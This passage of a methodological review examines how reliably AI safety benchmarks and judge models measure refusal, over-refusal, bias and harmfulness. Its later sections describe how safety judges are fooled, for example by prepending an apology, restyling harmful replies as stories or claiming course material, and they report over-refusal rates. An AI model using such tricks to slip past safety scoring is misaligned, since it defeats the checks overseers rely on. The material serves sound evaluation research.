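The scorers disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts, at 0.197, compared with 0.107 on StrongREJECT's. HarmEval's builders kept prompts that an automatic classifier rated as highly toxic, which selects for offensive wording. StrongREJECT's builders looked for questions with specific, checkable answers. If these selection methods explain the difference, benchmark builders could reduce disagreement between scorers by choosing their prompts better.

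The choice of benchmark also changed the order of the models, mostly in the middle. With the ForbiddenQuestions scorer excluded, Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. The finance model WiroAI-Finance moved across nine places, and the medical model Meditron3 across six. Some of this pattern is expected, because a model at the end of a ranking can move in only one direction, and models with similar unsafe rates swap places easily. Still, evaluators seldom need a benchmark to tell a cautious model from one stripped of its refusals, whereas comparing ordinary models is harder, and those comparisons depended on which benchmark was used.

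### Agreement by harm category

The study also includes an exploratory multitrait-multimethod analysis, with harm categories as traits and benchmarks as methods. For each category, the convergent figure is the average Spearman correlation between benchmarks, which measures how similarly they rank the 13 models. The discriminant figure is the average correlation between that category and the others within the same benchmark. A category passes Campbell and Fiske's third criterion if its convergent figure is higher than its discriminant figure.

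| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
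| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell conclude that benchmarks rank models similarly for concrete kinds of misuse, such as fraud, but not for categories where context matters, such as privacy.

The prompts on which scorers disagreed most suggest how this could happen. Some were questions about how a person might react if someone collected their travel history without consent, and scorers differed on whether an ethical reflection counts as unsafe engagement. Others were questions about how "I could" use phone calls to obtain someone's personal details, and scorers differed on whether to weigh the user's stated intent or how specific the reply was. On race and politics, models often refused but added an explanation, which may be flagged under a broad rubric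 about ethical concerns. Most of the recurring disputes involved personal information, which is consistent with privacy's place at the bottom of the table.

A rubric lowers a rank correlation only if it affects some models more than others. For example, HarmEval's scorer may rate a model that writes long reflections on privacy as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer rates it as safe. A terse model that occasionally gives usable details may do worse under JailbreakBench's scorer.

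### What 13 models can support

For two benchmarks and 13 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.54 to 0.95. Averaging over several pairs of benchmarks narrows this interval somewhat, but every pair uses the same models, and some are variants of one another. Differences of less than 0.03 in either direction are far too small to distinguish from zero. The first seven categories are effectively tied, so the split between four passes and three failures means little.

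The abliterated models also make the rankings look more alike. If two of them always took the two least safe places, Gemma 2 always came out safest, and the other ten models fell in a random order each time, two rankings would still correlate at about 0.54 on average. The abliterated models raise both the convergent and the discriminant figures, because a model that has lost its tendency to refuse will probably do badly on fraud, malware and physical harm. Repeating the analysis without those models would show how much of the agreement they account for.

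Each "method" here is a whole benchmark, including its prompts, judge model, rubric and threshold. The low figure for privacy could therefore mean that the scorers disagree, that the prompts differ, or that the benchmarks use one label for different things, since the team matched categories by name. The methods are also not fully separate. HarmEval, HEx-PHI and StrongREJECT all use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so some of their agreement may come from how that model scores responses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, calls for genuinely different methods, as Campbell and Fiske did.

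The analysis also leaves out correlations between different categories on different benchmarks. Without them, nobody can tell how much of a convergent correlation of 0.8 comes from the category and how much from models' general tendency to answer harmful requests. For a sharper test, an evaluator could use the crossed data to treat the scorer alone as the method and compare, for example, privacy rankings from the Llama judge and the GPT-4o-mini judges on the same replies.

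None of these objections undermines the finding about levels. Even without the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, the unsafe rate for one set of replies varied almost fourfold across the other scorers, and this result doesn't depend on having many models or on the multitrait-multimethod analysis. The finding that middle ranks are unstable also holds for these 13 models, though the ranks might be more or less stable in a different set.

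It is plausible but unproven that the benchmarks disagree about privacy, politics and hate. Random error probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. A score's expected correlation with anything else is at most the square root of its own reliability, so privacy scores that correlate at 0.685 with other categories should have a reliability of at least 0.47. Two scores that reliable should correlate at 0.47 or more if they measure the same thing, but the privacy scores correlate at 0.29. The politics and hate scores also correlate less than this reasoning predicts. However, with 13 models, a single correlation of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.26.

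The evidence for the concrete categories is weaker than the high correlations suggest. Benchmarks rank models similarly on fraud, but a benchmark also ranks models in nearly the same order on fraud as on other harms. A general tendency to comply could produce both results, so the correlations do not show that any benchmark measures fraud in particular.

### Separating harshness from disagreement about rank

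The standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099 combine two effects. One scorer may be harsher than another on every model or just on some, and only the second effect changes the ranking. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, estimates the two separately. It treats the conditions of a measurement, such as the prompts or the raters, as samples from a larger set that would have been equally acceptable. Each set is called a facet. The universe score of a person or model is the average it would get over all acceptable conditions.

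Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, illustrates the method with a writing test in which several raters grade essays on several prompts. In the first step, a generalizability study estimates how much variance each source contributes. In Brennan's hypothetical data, the components are:

- 0.25 for real differences between people
- 0.15 for people doing better on some prompts than on others
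- 0.04 for raters favoring different people
- 0.12 for everything left over
- 0.06 for differences in how hard the prompts are
- 0.02 for differences in how severe the raters are.

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in people's average scores that reflects real differences, when the aim is to rank them:

G = σ²(person) / [σ²(person) + σ²(person × prompt)/n + σ²(person × rater)/m + σ²(rest)/(nm)]

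where n is the number of prompts and m the number of raters. With three prompts and two raters, G = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.74. The second step, a decision study, uses the same components to predict how other designs would perform. Each person's essays get six readings in that design. Six prompts with one rater would also need six readings and give 0.75, while one prompt with six raters would give only 0.59, because the prompts are the larger source of error.

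The formula leaves out prompt difficulty and rater severity because they affect everyone equally. They matter when someone compares a score with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, and including them lowers the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.68. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of scorer and prompt swaps is directly relevant to fixed standards, such as a threshold for releasing a model, but less relevant to rankings. A generalizability study could use their design of models, prompt sets and scorers to estimate how much each source of variation affects the rankings.

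### A generalizability study of safety scores

Gringras (*Safety Under Scaffolding*, 2026) applied the theory to leading models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. One facet was the benchmark, and the four used covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The other facet was the scaffold, the software that passes a task to the model. Gringras compared a plain call to the model, a loop with simple tools, a setup in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, and "map-reduce", which splits a question into parts and combines the answers.

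An initial breakdown of 60,112 answers from six models gave these shares of the variance:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 77.6% |

The remainder is large because each answer is either safe or unsafe and the questions differ from one another. The 15.1 percent of variance due to the benchmark mainly reflects difficulty. With plain calls, models passed 91 percent of the bias questions and 34 percent of the sycophancy questions, but that gap alone doesn't show how the models rank. For rankings, the important comparison is between models' particular strengths and weaknesses on individual benchmarks, which accounted for 1.9 percent of the variance, and their overall differences in safety, which accounted for 1.5 percent.

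Gringras then calculated G for the average over all benchmarks and scaffolds. Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy data, which left five models and 80 average scores. G was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88. The models' universe scores had an estimated variance of 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. A G of 0.25 therefore implies a standard error of about 4.5 points in a model's composite score, which is larger than the typical difference between models.

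Expanding the test to 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51, according to Gringras's decision study. If nearly all the error came from the benchmarks, G would be expected to be about that high, and reaching 0.80 would take nearly 50 benchmarks.

These estimates are sensitive to which data are included. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises G to 0.58. The estimate was 0.00 before Gringras removed faulty records, including 2,000 answers from the wrong version of Gemini, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite that earlier near-zero result. Gringras concludes that deployment decisions should not be based on a composite safety score. The data justify that caution, but they do not show that the composite is unreliable, because the interval also includes values that would indicate good reliability.

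A low G also means something different here than in the writing test. The formula treats the benchmarks as interchangeable samples of one attribute and counts any disagreement between them as error. But a model can be truthful and still refuse too much, so good measures of different attributes should rank models differently. Some of this disagreement may therefore reflect discriminant validity. Gringras's design cannot separate error from discriminant validity, because each benchmark has its own attribute, prompts and scoring procedure. Khan and Hadfield-Menell varied the scorer independently of the prompts, but all their benchmarks concern harmful requests. The high correlations they found between categories are compatible with Gringras's low G, because they compared similar tests on models that differed enormously in willingness to refuse.

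Gringras did score some replies in two ways, and the results depended heavily on the scorer. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by keywords. On 11,622 replies, the chance-corrected agreement between the keyword labels and a judge model's labels was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect. Two judge models reached 0.86 on a sample. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In one of them, keywords flagged 160 of 407 intermediate replies as leaking information, while the judge model flagged 18.

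The scaffold results also have a measurement problem. Map-reduce lowered the average share of safe answers from 75.9 to 68.6 percent, mostly on multiple-choice benchmarks. When map-reduce split up a question, the separate calls usually didn't include the answer options. Gringras reran 200 of the questions on five models with the options restored, which recovered 40 to 91 percent of the loss for four of the models but none of it for Llama 4.

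To examine format more directly, Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7 percent with multiple choice to 53.3 percent with open-ended questions. The best model also changed, from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. But an answer key scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the scorer changed along with the format.

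## Concept against test format across 56 benchmarks

Two benchmarks may rank models similarly because they measure the same concept or because they share a format, such as multiple choice. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares these explanations using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 test safety.

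Benchmark builders describe what they measure in inconsistent terms, so the team first grouped benchmarks that measure the same concept. For each benchmark, it took a short phrase from the paper that introduced it. The team kept the existing category if HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, had assigned one, and grouped the rest by similarity. For example, a "content safety" dataset and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" both went under "safety detection". This produced four capability concepts and seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behavior and bias. Some of these are very broad, such as "unsafe behavior", which covers both sycophancy and knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

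Few if any AI benchmarks have enough evidence of validity to serve as a standard for the others, so Desai and colleagues compared groups of benchmarks. This reduces the effect of any one faulty benchmark, but not the effect of errors that most benchmarks in a group share.

They excluded eight benchmarks because they did not trust the rankings. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. The other four ranked three models differently than HELM had, apparently because of how the models formatted their answers. One of these, bAbI, came with an instruction to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

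### Agreement between rankings

For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, the team calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the models. It then averaged these correlations separately for pairs with the same concept and pairs with different concepts. Models from one family tend to score alike, so the team estimated uncertainty by resampling whole families.

The average correlation between benchmarks of the same capability was 0.29 higher than between benchmarks of the same safety concept. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. But with summarization left out, capability benchmarks correlated just as strongly, on average, with benchmarks of other capabilities as with benchmarks of the same one. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the capability benchmarks show convergent but not discriminant validity, while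 many of the safety benchmarks lack even convergent validity.

Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not make the safety benchmarks bad. What counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the norms applied, and one concept may combine attributes that need not occur together. In the bias group, for example, DiscrimEval tests for discrimination in decisions about people, while another benchmark rewards models for treating groups differently when the context calls for it. A model could do well on one and badly on the other even if both benchmarks were sound. But because agreement is weak, a developer cannot substitute one of these benchmarks for another and expect a similar ranking.

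### One latent trait or two

The team also analyzed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong. It used a simple item response model, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the language model's latent trait θ and the item's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For each pair of benchmarks, the team compared two versions of this equation. One gave each language model a single trait θ for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate θ for each. The team fitted both versions to 80 percent of the answers and predicted the rest. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. ΔAUC is the AUC with two traits minus the AUC with one. A value near zero means one trait predicts the answers about as well as two.

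| Pair of benchmarks | Mean ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The last value is the largest for any pairing of concepts. Refusal and over-refusal rankings also correlate at −0.42 on average. Both scores count desirable behavior, so the negative correlation means models that refuse more harmful requests tend to answer fewer harmless ones. Desai and colleagues treat these two concepts as an exception to the generally poor discrimination they found.

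### Why a negative correlation leaves the question open

Two tests can correlate negatively because they measure the same attribute in opposite directions, like a refusal score and an attack success score that counts every reply that isn't a refusal. In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) therefore define discriminant validity by the absolute value of the correlation, corrected for measurement error, which must be low enough that the measures can reasonably be regarded as measuring distinct constructs.

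The correlation's absolute value of 0.42 is well below 1, which suggests two constructs, but it has not been corrected for measurement error. Suppose refusal benchmarks correlated at 0.4 with one another and over-refusal benchmarks at 0.8. If these invented figures were used as reliabilities, Spearman's correction would give 0.42/√(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.74, and the case for two constructs would be weaker.

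The ΔAUC of 0.062 is harder to interpret because the one-trait version cannot represent an inverse relationship between benchmarks. In that version, a higher θ raises the chance of success on every item. Suppose Model X passes 90 percent of refusal items and 30 percent of over-refusal items, Model Y passes 30 and 90 percent, and all the items are equally difficult. With one trait, both models would have the same θ, and the AUC would be 0.50, no better than chance. Separate traits would give 0.81, so ΔAUC would be 0.31. If the over-refusal scores were reversed, so that refusing a harmless request counted as a pass, X would pass 90 and 70 percent, and Y would pass 30 and 10 percent. One trait would then rank the models correctly on both benchmarks, and ΔAUC would fall to zero, even though the models' replies were the same.

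Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe behavior scores for this reason before comparing them with capability scores, but they don't mention doing the same for over-refusal. Some of the 0.062 may therefore reflect the direction of scoring. Repeating the analysis with the over-refusal scores reversed would show how much.

A judge model could also cause part of the negative correlation. If it mistakes apologetic but helpful replies for refusals, an apologetic model scores higher on refusal and lower on over-refusal. The team tested this by rescoring four sets of prompts with a second judge, which changed the correlation from −0.42 to −0.48. The result therefore does not depend on one judge, although both could make the same mistake.

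### Willingness to refuse and ability to discriminate

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection theory to separate two attributes that affect both refusal and over-refusal. Discriminability, d′, is how well a model's refusals distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, c, is the model's threshold for refusing, and a lower value means that it refuses more readily. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

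d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. The models below are invented.

| Model | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| C | 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| E | 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% |

Models A, B and C differ only in threshold, and their refusal and over-refusal rates rise together. Across D, B and E, which differ only in discriminability, one rate rises as the other falls. Each benchmark reflects both attributes, so the correlation between refusal and over-refusal depends on which attribute varies more among the models in the study.

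Both attributes varied substantially among the 13 models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested. System prompts mainly changed the threshold. The average criterion was 0.55 with prompts that told models to prioritize answering and 0.30 with prompts that told them to prioritize refusing unsafe requests, and every model had a higher criterion with the answering prompts. Three of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, received only 28 to 30 requests, so their values are rough.

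This mixture could help explain why studies disagree about how closely refusal and over-refusal are related. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) found a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between the rates at which 32 models refused toxic and safe prompts. The correlation would be −0.89 if the scores counted desirable behavior, as they do in the −0.42 result. *OR-Bench* used safe prompts that several large models had already refused, which may have made differences in refusal threshold especially visible.

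By contrast, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models. It counts a reply to a toxic prompt as a failure only if the reply is unsafe, so a model can avoid failure without refusing. Several models also gave almost no unsafe replies to toxic prompts, which left little variation to correlate. Airavata did badly on both measures, refusing 40.7 percent of harmless prompts and giving unsafe replies to 11.7 percent of toxic ones.

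In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening internal directions associated with refusal made models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and narrowed at higher ones. But models that are equally safe on one test can still differ greatly in over-refusal. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two defenses with matched safety on HarmBench and found that one model refused 66 percent of OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts, while the other refused 99 percent.

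### Does format matter more than concept?

Desai and colleagues tested the effect of benchmark design in two ways. First, they took bias benchmarks that score race and gender separately. If these scores measured racial bias and gender bias in general, gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than race and gender scores from the same benchmark. Instead, the correlations within a benchmark were higher by 0.72 on average. The scores clearly fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, though two scores from one benchmark share a definition of bias as well as a format.

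The second test used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The team recorded whether each pair of benchmarks shared a concept and whether it shared a format. They then used a regression to estimate how well each kind of similarity predicted the correlation between the two benchmarks, holding the other kind constant. Ordinary significance tests would be misleading because each benchmark appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The team therefore used a partial Mantel test, which repeatedly shuffles the benchmarks' identities and checks how often chance produces an equally strong relationship. "Partial" means that the test controls for a second kind of similarity.

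| How the team coded format | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free response with exact matching, or free response with a judge model | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Judge model or no judge model | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three formats, both format and concept predicted agreement, format more strongly. With only two formats, concept had no positive effect. Desai and colleagues conclude that shared use of a judge model predicts similar rankings better than a shared concept does.

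As a claim about what causes the agreement, this would be much less secure, because format and concept nearly coincide in these data. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use a judge model, while none of the eight reasoning or two comprehension benchmarks does. These 20 benchmarks form 190 pairs:

| | Both or neither use a judge | Only one uses a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 65 | 9 |
| Different concepts | 26 | 90 |

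All nine pairs in the top right cell involve the same benchmark, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench. It is the only refusal benchmark scored without a judge. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests, which may be an effect of the shared format. But choosing between two options is also a different task from declining a request in a free response, so this benchmark may measure something other than refusal.

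Of the 26 pairs in the bottom left cell, 16 match a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark. Capability benchmarks tend to rank models alike regardless of concept, so these pairs make sharing a concept look unimportant. The three-format coding separates multiple-choice reasoning tests, such as questions from the American law school admission test, from free-response ones, such as arithmetic problems. A pair with one test of each kind shares a concept but not a format, which may be why concept regains some predictive power under this coding.

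The regression therefore shows that judge-scored refusal tests rank models differently from the other tests, but not whether the judge or the concept of refusal causes the difference. Replacing the default judge did not change the difference between the two coefficients, but a judge still scored the same benchmarks, so the replacement could not separate the two explanations. To separate them, researchers would need to present the same harmful requests in both formats and have a judge model score some of the reasoning questions.

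### Testing whether a benchmark has the wrong label

The team examined individual benchmarks with what it calls a relabeling test. The test takes a benchmark's average absolute correlation with benchmarks of a proposed concept and subtracts its average absolute correlation with the others in its current group. If a bias benchmark correlated at 0.45 with reasoning benchmarks and 0.30 with other bias benchmarks, the result would be 0.15, which favors relabeling it as reasoning.

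| Benchmark | Current concept | Proposed concept | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-accuracy | Bias | Reasoning | 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23) |
| DecodingTrust-Fair | Bias | Knowledge | 0.14 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24) |
| OR-Bench | Over-refusal | Reasoning, knowledge or comprehension | −0.62 to −0.52 |

BBQ tests models with questions about social situations that invite stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or may just reason poorly. This ambiguity matters because developers rely on BBQ's accuracy score. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that the team found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

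Format may also contribute to the BBQ result, because BBQ-accuracy and half of the reasoning benchmarks are multiple choice. In Gringras's comparison of formats, five models scored from 90.0 to 96.7 percent on 60 BBQ questions in multiple choice and from 97.5 to 100 percent when the questions were open-ended. Most of the spread between models therefore disappeared in the open-ended format, but the scorer also changed, and scores near 100 percent leave little room for differences.

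In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as education, race and gender. It scores worse if its predictions differ more between groups. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge of real inequalities might produce larger gaps, which would explain why the score correlates negatively with knowledge. The relabeling test can detect this negative correlation because it uses absolute values. But the team chose the hypothesis after seeing the high correlations in the same data, so the evidence is weaker than the interval makes it look.

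Both results also depend on the comparison group. Bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that almost any concept with a moderate correlation could look like a better label. The test is better evidence that BBQ-accuracy and DecodingTrust-Fair fit poorly with the other bias benchmarks than that they measure reasoning or knowledge.

OR-Bench, included as a contrasting case, clearly kept its label. Language models made its harmless prompts by rewriting harmful ones, so it should have little in common with tests of reasoning or reading. However, its group contains only two other benchmarks, and all three use a judge model, while none of the capability benchmarks does, so the result could reflect format as well as concept. Comparing OR-Bench with the refusal benchmarks would be a harder test, because nearly all of those use judges too.

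### Older and newer models

The team repeated its main analyses separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight of nine results held in both groups, so the findings do not depend on outdated models. The average correlation between refusal and over-refusal weakened from −0.51 in the older models to −0.30 in the newer ones, while format's advantage over concept, with the two-format coding, grew from 0.43 to 0.84. OR-Bench still fitted its own label better in both groups, but with half as many models the intervals included zero. Both groups were tested on the same benchmarks in the same formats, so format and concept still overlapped.

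## Response length, tone and other surface features as shared artifacts

Refusals tend to be short and apologetic, while replies that comply with a harmful request tend to be long and direct. A scorer can therefore get most verdicts right from length or tone, without assessing whether a reply would help anyone cause harm. If several scorers do this, refusal, jailbreak and harmfulness scores will correlate even among models whose replies provide equally little help with causing harm.

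Suppose two models both withhold everything dangerous. Model A answers every harmful request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Model B never apologizes and instead writes two paragraphs about the risks and where to find help. A metric that searches for stock refusal phrases would count Model B's replies as successful jailbreaks. A judge model that scores apologetic replies as safer would also rate Model A higher, and so would a harmfulness grader that counts length as detail. All three metrics would agree that Model A is safer, but only because of style.

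Some scorers use length as an explicit rule. The rule-based judge in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) counts any reply under 50 characters as a refusal. The researchers chose that threshold without validating it, and they report the judge's results only for comparison.

Response length also affected measurements in early jailbreak research. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that attack success rates based on phrase matching could change by up to 30 percent depending on how many tokens (word fragments) the evaluator let the model generate. A likely reason is that a longer reply has more room for one of the refusal phrases being matched. Earlier papers had not used a common limit, so the team fixed it at 512 tokens. The team also tested classifiers on replies that refuse and then comply, and on random harmless paragraphs.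 Many of the classifiers then in use performed poorly on these tests.

High agreement with human labels does not rule out such artifacts. If 80 percent of the safe replies in a labeled dataset contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies can agree with the labelers most of the time. Evaluators can also test for these artifacts by editing the feature while keeping the content fixed, comparing replies of equal length, adjusting the correlation for length, or adding a metric that deliberately ignores content.

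### Adding an apology to an unchanged reply

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) made the best-known edits of this kind. They collected 2,303 pairs of replies to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation, self-harm and toxicity. Eleven judge models (versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Command R) chose the safer reply in each pair or called a tie. The edits put an apology and a statement of refusal before a reply, attached a fake source, added a closing offer of further help, or reworded the reply to make it longer.

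In one test, a judge compared a reply with an edited copy of the same reply, so the right answer was always a tie. The score was the share of comparisons that the edited copy won minus the share it lost. In the other test, which was closer to real use, the judge compared replies from two different models. The researchers edited all of one model's replies and recorded how much its win rate changed.

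| Edit | Net preference for the edited copy (range over 11 judges) | Change in a model's win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49% to +97% | −8 to +15 |
| Authority (fake source) | −48% to +2% | −8 to 0 |
| Greater length | −25% to +8% | −2 to 0 |
| Offer of further help | −17% to +10% | −1 to +2 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the most extreme preference for apologies, which the paper gives as 97 percent in one place and 98 percent in another. That figure measures the bias's consistency more than its strength, because even a slight preference can decide every comparison between otherwise identical replies. When the replies also differed in other ways, the same apology moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rates by 15 points. This shift is the better guide to the bias's effect in practice, and it is still large enough to reverse a close comparison.

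The direction of a judge's bias matters as much as its size. Nine of the eleven judges favored the apology, so two metrics built on any of those nine would probably share the artifact. Command R had a strong bias against the apology. If one metric used Command R and the other used GPT-4 Turbo, tone would lower the correlation between them instead of raising it.

Seven judges preferred the shorter version, contrary to the common belief that judges reward long answers, and no model's win rate moved by more than about two points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that earlier studies had often lengthened answers in ways that could also improve them, whereas their rewording kept the meaning the same. Command R's judgments of the longer versions are less trustworthy because it wrote them.

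Judges that agreed with people more often were not reliably less sensitive to these edits. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, did better than most single judges but was still affected by apologies.

### Rewriting replies in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 whole replies that people had labeled, half of them harmful, turning each into a bulleted list, a formal news item or a story. A person then labeled the new versions, and these labels matched the original labels at least 99 percent of the time. The table gives each judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful replies that it labeled safe.

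| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The three increases under storytelling amount to only 12, 10 and 5 of the 50 harmful replies, so their exact size is uncertain. But the same three judges also made fewer false alarms on the harmless stories. They were more likely to call a reply safe whatever it contained, as we would expect from an artifact. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, flagged more harmless stories.

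Some real attacks, such as DeepInception, prompt the model to write fiction. A classifier that labels stories as safe would understate how often these attacks succeed.

### Replications from 2026

Two studies repeated the apology test on judges that label a single reply safe or unsafe. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) put "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that request" in front of harmful replies from HarmBench. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench. Its edit added a phrase after the refusal that presented the rest as hypothetical. Both studies left the original reply unchanged and counted how many correct "unsafe" verdicts changed to "safe".

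| Judge | Study | Verdicts changed by the refusal sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gao | 88% (of 16) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gao | 83% (of 47) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Gao | 39% (of 175) |
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | Zhou and colleagues | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | Zhou and colleagues | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Zhou and colleagues | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Zhou and colleagues | 3.5% |
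| Qwen-Plus | Zhou and colleagues | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Zhou and colleagues | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Zhou and colleagues | 0.3% |

The two Qwen2.5 figures are based on few replies because those judges had initially missed most of the harmful ones. Zhou and colleagues also showed most judges the same input three times to measure how often they contradicted themselves. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 0.5 percent of replies, far below 19.9 percent. DeepSeek-Chat did so on 4.8 percent, so its 3.5 percent may be just noise.

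The weakness is specific to particular scorers. Under GPT-4o-mini's general rubric, a reply that refuses and then supplies operational detail already counted as unsafe. Using a shorter rubric with the same model, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only actionable content, removed over nine-tenths of the effect. Llama Guard 4 had a different weakness. It changed 12.3 percent of its verdicts when the reply began by claiming to be material for a university course, while GPT-4o-mini changed only 1 percent.

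A refusal sentence makes a claim about the reply, so it changes more than tone. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at edits that added commentary, such as disclaimers and moralizing, but no new claim, the effect fell to 2.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 1.7 percent for Llama Guard 4 and at most 0.6 percent for the other language-model judges. Some of these edits made judges stricter. With a disclaimer added, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten harmful replies it had previously missed.

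In these results, the apology effect looks like a serious fault in some cheap judges and a minor one in better judges. Neither study tested frontier models as judges, so how they respond to apologies is unknown.

The newer evidence on length mostly concerns general quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench and found values below 0.011 for all of them, an order of magnitude smaller than in studies from 2023. *Judging the Judges* (2026), however, tested five judges with padded answers and found that three favored the padded version, Claude favored the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The two papers define the bias differently, which may explain much of the contrast.

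### Style differences that nobody planted

Editing replies shows which features a scorer can react to, but models also differ in style without any editing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four safety judges against 6,642 human labels on replies from four models. The judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the reply and which attack had produced it, and fell close to chance in some combinations. The paper warns that a model may look robust only because its style leads judges to miss harmful replies. Its labels cover only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, so the set is unusually hard.

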